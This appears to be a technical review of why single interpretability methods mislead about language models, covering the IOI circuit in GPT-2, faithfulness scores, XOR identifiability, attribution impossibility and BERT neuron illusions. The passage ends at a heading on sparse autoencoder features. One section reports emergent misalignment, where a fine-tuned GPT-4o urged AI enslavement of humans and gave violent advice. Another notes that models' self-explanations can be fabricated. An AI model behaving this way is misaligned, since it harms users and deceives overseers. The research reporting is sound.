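# The pitfalls of relying on a single interpretation method for complex language models

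## Local and global explanations, and what is meant by emergent behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Engineers train the model on text to set its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, so interpretability researchers try to recover them after training. An interpretation method is any procedure that uses a model's inputs, outputs or internals to support a claim about why the model behaves as it does. For example, researchers can score the words of a prompt, switch off parts of the network, or simply ask the model to explain its behaviour.

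Studies often apply one method to one set of prompts and then draw a conclusion about the model. That conclusion may not hold for other prompts, for reworded versions of the same prompts, or for the same model after more training.

### How a transformer produces a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the last token gives weights to the earlier tokens and draws information mainly from those with the most weight. Researchers say that the head "attends" to them. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts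 add to the vector instead of replacing it, and in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Rai, Zhou and colleagues write the update as a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score that is higher for more likely tokens, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The intermediate numbers that a model computes are its activations, which change with every input, while its parameters stay the same.

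### One sentence as a test case

An English speaker would complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". John is the subject of the main clause and Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Its prompts come from 15 templates, which are sentence patterns that a program fills with names, places and objects.

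Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to words that are neither name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretation methods, took the same model's most likely token as its answer and measured 92% accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set of IOI prompts. So even the claim that GPT-2 small can do this task depends on the choice of prompts and scoring rule.

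### Three scopes of explanation

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions. A local explanation is a claim about why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation is a claim about how the model, or a component of it, works across all inputs. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a local explanation as a function of a model and an input, and a global explanation as a function of the model alone.

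Much of the research falls between local and global explanations, at the level of a task. A task-level explanation is a claim about how the model handles a whole set of inputs that people regard as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task is a human concept with no formal specification, and that researchers use a dataset to represent it. The model may not process every input in that dataset the same way.

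For the apple sentence, the three scopes come out roughly like this:

- Local: the model answered "Mary" here because "John" occurs twice in the sentence.
- Task-level: in sentences of this kind, the model finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one.
- Global: a certain attention head in layer 9 copies names, in whatever text it is processing.

Surveys distinguish local from global explanations in different ways. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, classify the IOI circuit as a global explanation, along with probes and the study of single heads. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats mechanistic work as a separate level alongside local and global explanation. Neither scheme indicates what range of inputs the evidence covers. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit on 15 templates,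 so calling it a global explanation implies a scope that nobody had tested. A truly global claim always goes beyond its evidence to some degree, because the inputs a language model can receive are practically unlimited.

### The standard methods, applied to the sentence

| Method | Question | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which words of the prompt moved the output, and how much? | One output |
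| Stated reasons and written reasoning | What account does the model itself produce? | One output |
| Activation patching | Which components change the output when their activations change? | A pair of inputs, usually averaged over a task |
| Circuit | Which components and connections together reproduce the behaviour? | One task |
| Probe | Does an activation carry information about a given property? | The probe's dataset, though readers often take it as global |
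| Sparse autoencoder | Which recurring features make up the activations? | One part of the model, across general text |
| Steering | Does adding this direction change the behaviour? | The prompts tested, though readers often take it as global |

**Feature attribution** scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The simplest version deletes one word at a time and records how far the logit difference falls. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each token's vector. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, divides credit for the output among the words. For the apple sentence, we would expect high scores for "Mary" and both occurrences of "John", and a very low score for "store". These scores don't show how the network compares the two Johns. Zhao and colleagues also point out that deletion treats words as independent and produces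 text unlike what the model normally processes. Deleting the second "John" makes the sentence ungrammatical, which may account for some of the fall in the logit difference.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For IOI, they could collect activations at the second name in many sentences, label each by whether the name had occurred before, and fit the classifier. High accuracy on new sentences would show that the activations carry this information, but not that the model uses it to choose "Mary". *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation for probes in general.

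**Activation patching** tests whether the model uses a given activation to produce its output. A researcher runs the model on the apple sentence, replaces one activation with the corresponding activation from another input, and sees how the output changes. Wang and colleagues took their replacements from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave an apple to", where no name repeats and no answer is right. They used path patching, a refinement that limits the replacement to chosen routes through the network. Replacing the output of any of three late heads made the logit difference drop sharply. Replacing the output of either of two other heads made it rise, which means that those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. The choice of replacement input affects what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues observe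 that if the replacement input only swaps a name for a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. The one that Wang and colleagues assembled has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its core works in three steps:

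1. Duplicate token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this to the end of the sentence, where it turns other heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The algorithm lists the names, removes the repeated one, and outputs the one that is left. The same study also shows the risk of judging a component's importance from a single test. Knocking out all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally move the name to the output began to do so. Someone who ran only that experiment would conclude that the name mover heads hardly matter.

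A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The sum only approximates the original activation, so it leaves out part of what the model computes. People try to label each feature, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. On the apple sentence, someone might label one of the active features "name that has already appeared". The label is a global claim because it is supposed to fit the feature on any text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* applies sparse features to IOI, where GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, and looks for signs of failure in the activations.

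**Steering** means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For IOI, a researcher could add a signal that marks Mary's position as the repeated one. If the output flipped to "John", the direction would be enough to change the answer, but the model might not use it in an ordinary run. The effect of steering also depends on which behaviour is tested. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model trained on risky financial advice scored 46.2% on an honesty test. Adding an honesty direction, taken from the model before that training, raised the score to 79.4%, which was higher than the original model's score. The same direction reduced the share of answers at odds with human values only from 40.7% to 24.2%, while the original model gave no such answers.

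The easiest method is to **ask the model for its reasons**, or to read the reasoning it writes before it answers (its chain of thought). A chat model would probably reply that John is giving the apple, so Mary must be receiving it. That explanation of the grammar is correct, but it would be just as correct whatever the attention heads had done. Singh and colleagues warn that such explanations are very prone to fabrication, especially when the model writes them after the answer. They trust reasoning written beforehand more, because the answer tends to follow from it, but add that its fidelity varies. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes a harder line in its title.

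### Scoring and comparing circuits

Circuits come with a standard score, and much of the evidence on whether explanations carry over rests on it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does; for a circuit, it is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces. Both Mueller and colleagues and Rai, Geva and Yao compute it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

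Here m is the logit difference, G is the full model and C is the circuit. To run "the circuit alone", researchers run the whole model and overwrite every activation outside the circuit, typically with activations from a replacement input. The empty circuit, ∅, is the model with every activation overwritten.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3.2. Faithfulness is then (3.2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.8, a common threshold. Discovery procedures often search for the smallest circuit that reaches it.

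The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the circuit leaves out the heads that push against "Mary", its logit difference may reach 5 and its faithfulness 1.25. It then favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which is a mismatch just as 0.75 would be. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues also report how far circuits lie from 1 in either direction. If the circuit keeps those opposing heads but omits the name movers, its logit difference may be −1 and its faithfulness −0.25, which is worse than the empty circuit's score.

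The faithfulness score also depends on the baseline. If the replacement activations had come from a sentence where "John" was the right answer, the empty circuit might have scored −4 instead of 0. A circuit that still reached 3.2 would then have a faithfulness of 7.2 / 8, or 0.9. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed that other ways of overwriting the activations can push the score for this circuit above 100% or below zero.

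Researchers compare the parts of two circuits using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 score only 50 / 150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computed the same ratio over components instead of connections for circuits from different tasks. In Google's Gemma-2 models, with one discovery method, overlaps between tasks ran from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and a Boolean logic task were identical. Picking out a name and evaluating a logical expression are different computations, so high overlap is weak evidence that two behaviours share a mechanism.

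### Two senses of "emergent"

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody trained for directly and that appears with scale, during training or after narrow fine-tuning. The term entered the language-model literature mainly through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of competing definitions, finds this one the most widely used in academic work. In practice, it means that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

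Abilities may seem to emerge suddenly partly because of how they are scored. An exact-match test gives no credit for nearly right answers. Wei and colleagues rechecked six of their tasks with a finer measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct text, and found improvement at model sizes where accuracy had not yet changed. They did not think scoring fully explained the jumps, because similar ones occur on classification tasks, where partly correct answers are not the issue. Abilities can also appear during a single training run, between one saved version of a model (a checkpoint) and the next.

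"Emergent" has since acquired another meaning. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, sometimes changes the model's behaviour far beyond what the dataset covers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also generated claims that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. They named this emergent misalignment. The effect also fits the earlier sense of "emergent", since it is nearly absent in weaker models and stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

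The apparent size of the effect again depends on the questions. The familiar figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight selected questions; on a set of 48 fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The cause is also disputed. The same paper considers two explanations. One is that the model infers from bad data what sort of author it is imitating, and the other is that the breadth of the misalignment is a by-product of how training adjusts the parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the question as open.

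Both kinds of emergence make explanations harder to reuse, because each explanation describes one checkpoint. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that a method applied only to the updated model cannot show whether the features it finds are new or were already in the earlier model. An explanation of the earlier model may also no longer fit the updated one.

### From a result to a claim about the model

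When a method shows X on certain inputs, researchers usually infer that the model does X in general. Wang and colleagues tested this inference on their own circuit. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they wrote passages in which both names repeat, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. GPT-2 small then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John instead, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

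This result supports the circuit explanation, which had suggested where the model would make mistakes, but it also shows its limits. Every name in those passages is repeated, so striking out repeated names would leave none, yet the model still preferred "Mary" about three times in four. Wang and colleagues write that they do not fully understand the mechanism in these cases, which involve attention patterns absent from their templates. Their experiments support the claim that GPT-2 small finds the repeated name and outputs the other on 15 templates. The broader claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by striking out repeated names also needs evidence from sentences outside those templates.

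## What theory says about whether an explanation is unique

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences outside its templates. Even on the templates, a different circuit or algorithm might fit the same evidence equally well, which would be a more basic problem. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation satisfies the criteria researchers have chosen. They point out that researchers tend to assume their explanations are identifiable without saying so, as when Wang and colleagues write of discovering "the circuit" for IOI.

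Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for instance if one is simply more detailed. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of simplification. Two such explanations conflict if they describe different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The network in their main example perfectly computes XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation has to state which simpler logical steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out. Researchers look for such explanations in two ways.

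In the **where-then-what** approach, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

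**What-then-where** starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Researchers test a mapping between neurons and steps with a form of activation patching, making the same swap in the network and in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found mappings with perfect accuracy for both, 159 in total, not counting any mapping contained in a larger one.

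A circuit from another XOR network of the same size shows how so many interpretations can fit. Its last hidden layer has two neurons, P and Q. P is on when the two inputs are the same, and Q is on when they differ. The output neuron can be interpreted as reversing P or as copying Q, and both interpretations give the right answer for all four possible inputs. Q also has more than one interpretation, because its activation falls into three ranges and the cutoff between "off" and "on" can go in either gap. With the lower cutoff, Q is instead on unless both inputs are 1. Two different gates fit this version of Q, since they disagree only about a combination of earlier activations that never occurs. The circuit has 24 valid interpretations in all.

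Some of the conflicts are superficial. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four of them fitted this second network. Two of the four amount to "at least one, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", which mean the same thing. The conflict over P and Q is more serious. Switching off P should change some of the answers if the output neuron reverses P, but none of them if it only copies Q.

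Larger networks had far more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations under where-then-what and 8 under what-then-where. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. These figures exclude networks where the search found no valid explanation, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

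Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations dropped significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a network with several tasks to use its activations more efficiently, leaving fewer spare components to support alternative explanations. Language models are vastly larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations given the earlier result on size, but they also learn vastly more tasks, which suggests fewer.

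Other changes to training helped little. Training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its final part, where each layer has three neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

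### Reading one attention pattern or one weight matrix

Researchers sometimes explain a transformer by examining a single part, such as the tokens that one head attends to. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this practice on Dyck languages, a task that people fully understand. A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. A head that worked this way would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention patterns of this kind.

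Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task without such a pattern. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer has already worked out the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, attention adds up a contribution from every bracket so far. If the model is to predict optimally on strings of any length, then under mild technical conditions each matched pair must cancel out:

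contribution of opening bracket + contribution of its closing bracket = 0

The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string, which does not change which closing bracket can come next. Suppose each pair left a nonzero remainder r. After n pairs, the total would include n × r. Because the model rescales the total to a fixed length, a large n would shrink the information about which bracket is still open to almost nothing, so r must be zero. Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for models that are only nearly optimal on strings of limited length.

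This condition barely constrains the attention pattern. Each contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a vector for that bracket, so a model can use very different weights if its vectors compensate. It can even give every earlier token the same weight. The matched brackets then cancel, the unmatched ones remain in the sum, and the feed-forward layer extracts the relevant one. A researcher who saw only this uniform pattern would learn nothing about brackets. According to the paper's abstract, the pattern can be "nearly randomized" without changing what the network does.

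Ordinary training might still tend to produce the readable solution, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. The researchers then compared attention patterns on the same string across 40 random starting points, using the sum of squared differences. The average was 2.20 for models with information about token positions and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they restricted the first layer to bracket type and depth, so a tighter design can make training runs produce similar attention patterns. Most of the patterns learned under such restrictions still did not look like a stack.

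A second theorem concerns weight matrices, the grids of parameters inside each layer. Wen and colleagues considered two transformers that compute different functions and a much larger transformer with random weights. They proved that, with high probability, setting some of the large model's weights to zero can make it approximate either of the other two, depending on which weights are zeroed. This holds even if one matrix, chosen in advance, must be identical in both resulting models. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell which function the model computes.

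These results are a reason not to explain a head by its attention pattern alone. A researcher also needs to know what the head writes to the residual stream and how later layers use it. Wang and colleagues did this for IOI by patching paths between heads. Wen and colleagues say their theorems do not contradict such circuit-level work. They accept that readable patterns can appear but expect them to be infrequent.

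### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Feature attribution condenses a model's behaviour into one score per input feature, so different models can receive the same scores. That alone would be harmless if the models differed only in ways that the user did not care about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they can differ in exactly the respect that the user wants to test. The theorem has three main premises:

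- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- **Richness of the model class.** The possible models include ones that behave in any way under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks with a common type of neuron, the ReLU, meet this condition.

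SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also requires some baseline values to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

Suppose that a user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, and decides from the attribution alone. The user's specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model in which the output rises. Sensitivity is the same figure for models in which it falls. The theorem states that for any decision rule,

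specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures, and a user who always answers "rises" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Under the premises, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the model's output is 5 at the input of interest and rises as the feature increases. By completeness, the feature's score is 5 minus the average output over the baseline. The score is 0 if that average is 5, and −3 if it is 8. A rich enough class contains models that behave identically near the input but have these different averages. The score therefore depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, even though the user is asking about its behaviour nearby.

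The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are uninformative for every model. It does not apply if the user knows enough to rule out most models, for example because the model is linear. It also does not cover methods that lack the two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem's richness condition requires only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood of the input, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as one about complex functions with many linear pieces. That paper also contains its own impossibility result for functions with one group of correlated features.

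Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since worst cases may not be typical. For a simple family of one-variable functions, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then tested trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when used to determine whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradient-based and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

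None of these experiments used text, and the proof covers inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. They suggest instead stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times with changed inputs. For example, to test whether the second "John" matters in the apple sentence, someone could replace it with other names and record the answers. Experiments are needed to find out how much attribution methods disagree on real text.

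### Maps that can match any algorithm to any network

What-then-where needs a map from the network's activations to the steps of the algorithm. In the XOR study, each step corresponded to particular neurons. Many researchers believe that language models instead store information in directions that involve many neurons, and they look for these directions with distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of the activations such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. A rotation is a linear map, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, also allows nonlinear maps.

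Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction the theory becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
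- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to host the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations still contain the whole input. A complicated enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select activations that produce the required output. The match then comes from the map's own computation, so it is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

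Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the IOI task and the Pythia models, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Their algorithm decides whether the names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA and outputs the right one. With a flexible non-linear map, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random, untrained weights. Those models cannot do the task, so a match appeared even where the last assumption fails. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely, although they sometimes scored higher than the model.

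The flexible map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The main experiments had also used separate test sentences, so an ordinary held-out set was not enough to show that the map had learned something narrow. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

They recommend linear maps where a researcher has reason to think the model stores the information linearly. Otherwise the researcher has to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers who use probes face the same trade-off.

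### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. They explain the risk with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

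output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0 in an ordinary run, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit gives the same output. Someone who looked only at outputs could conclude that the network stores its input along the mixed direction, although the second unit has no effect in an ordinary run.

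Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched the MLP in layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role, and the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each patch with the disconnected part of the direction removed.

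| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name. Patching along the direction in the MLP layer roughly halved the logit difference, even though patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which by definition cannot influence the output on its own, eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues regard only the residual stream direction as a faithful account of what the model does.

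Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true carrier of the signal. Without the part that later computation ignores, patching that unit raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase from 1 to 5. The check would therefore reject the explanation that both sides consider correct.

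Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because a different choice of coordinates swaps the roles of the directions. But they argue that in a real transformer, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix activations from separate components. Taken at face value, their patching results would also suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components carries the signal, which they think is implausible.

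The two groups agree on the measurements but interpret them differently. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and also flipped about 4% of answers through the MLP layer and 70% through the residual stream. They take the 4% to mean that the method found nothing in the MLP layer, so there was no illusion to explain. They add that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half while the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one signal, so three components that each shifted it by half could together change the answer.

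Wu and colleagues are more critical of a further experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction would probably not work for other facts. The published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an additional author. It attributes the illusions to naive approaches and says the effect is strongest when the method overfits a small dataset.

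### Whether uniqueness matters

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets a researcher control the model's behaviour, while Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathway the model uses when nobody intervenes. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can provide control without being part of the model's normal computation. That may be enough for steering but not for monitoring, because a dormant pathway carries no signal in ordinary runs.

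Méloux and colleagues set out the pragmatic position more generally. If an explanation predicts behaviour and helps people change it, it may not matter that other explanations exist. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

The comparison holds only while the rival explanations make the same predictions. The two formulations of mechanics agree in every case, but two explanations of a language model may agree only on the prompts researchers used to find them. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues predicted the effects of swaps almost perfectly until the names changed. Even for XOR, where four inputs cover every possible case, the interpretations based on P and Q predict different effects from switching off a neuron. A pragmatist therefore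 still has to say which predictions the explanation must get right, and test them.

The proofs and toy experiments show that common criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. They do not show that any particular circuit in a language model is wrong, or how many other explanations meet the same criteria. The XOR networks have fewer than ten neurons, the bracket models have two layers, and the attribution theorem covers the worst case in a large class of models. Training on natural language might rule out many of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility but think anyone who relies on it should show why the problem disappears at scale. Researchers cannot count every possible explanation of a large model, but they can check whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it.

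## Explanations retested on different text

Researchers usually state claims about neurons, directions and SAE features as if they applied to all text, but the evidence for each claim comes from a particular body of text. They can test a claim by repeating the analysis on text from a different source. Some claims hold up well, while others turn out to describe the original text more than the model.

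### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers use BERT, a transformer Google introduced in 2018, mainly to represent sentences as vectors, not to write text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether its individual neurons have recognisable meanings. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the final layer computes at a marker before the first word, and treated each as the activation of one neuron. They then read the sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly.

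The top sentences for neuron 221 differed across three collections of text, even though the model was the same. In questions from the website Quora, they were questions about what particular songs mean, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", and the neuron seemed to encode song titles. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

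To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They picked 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, each of which mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random draw.

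Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but for only 14% of 29 randomly drawn sets of sentences, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. However, both also found a pattern for 82% of the random directions. These are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to have meanings of their own, but by this test they looked as meaningful as single neurons. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

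Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, distinct enough that a linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence comes from. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore differ between corpora, which explains why the pattern changes. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences at the far end of a direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction represents, which explains why there is a pattern at all. The third is annotator error. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another recorded 23 in 40.

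The paper uses "local" and "global" to describe the geometry of concepts, not the scope of an explanation. A concept is global if moving in a particular direction makes it more common from any starting point in the vector space. It is dataset-level if this holds only in the region one corpus occupies, and local if the sentences expressing it cluster together but no such direction exists. The explanation "neuron 221 encodes song titles" is global in the usual sense, even if song titles are a local concept in the paper's sense.

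BERT does have some global directions. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, this held for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and token, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, although chance would produce almost none. Someone who reads a neuron's top sentences in only one corpus cannot tell these few stable relationships from the many that hold only in that corpus.

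### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

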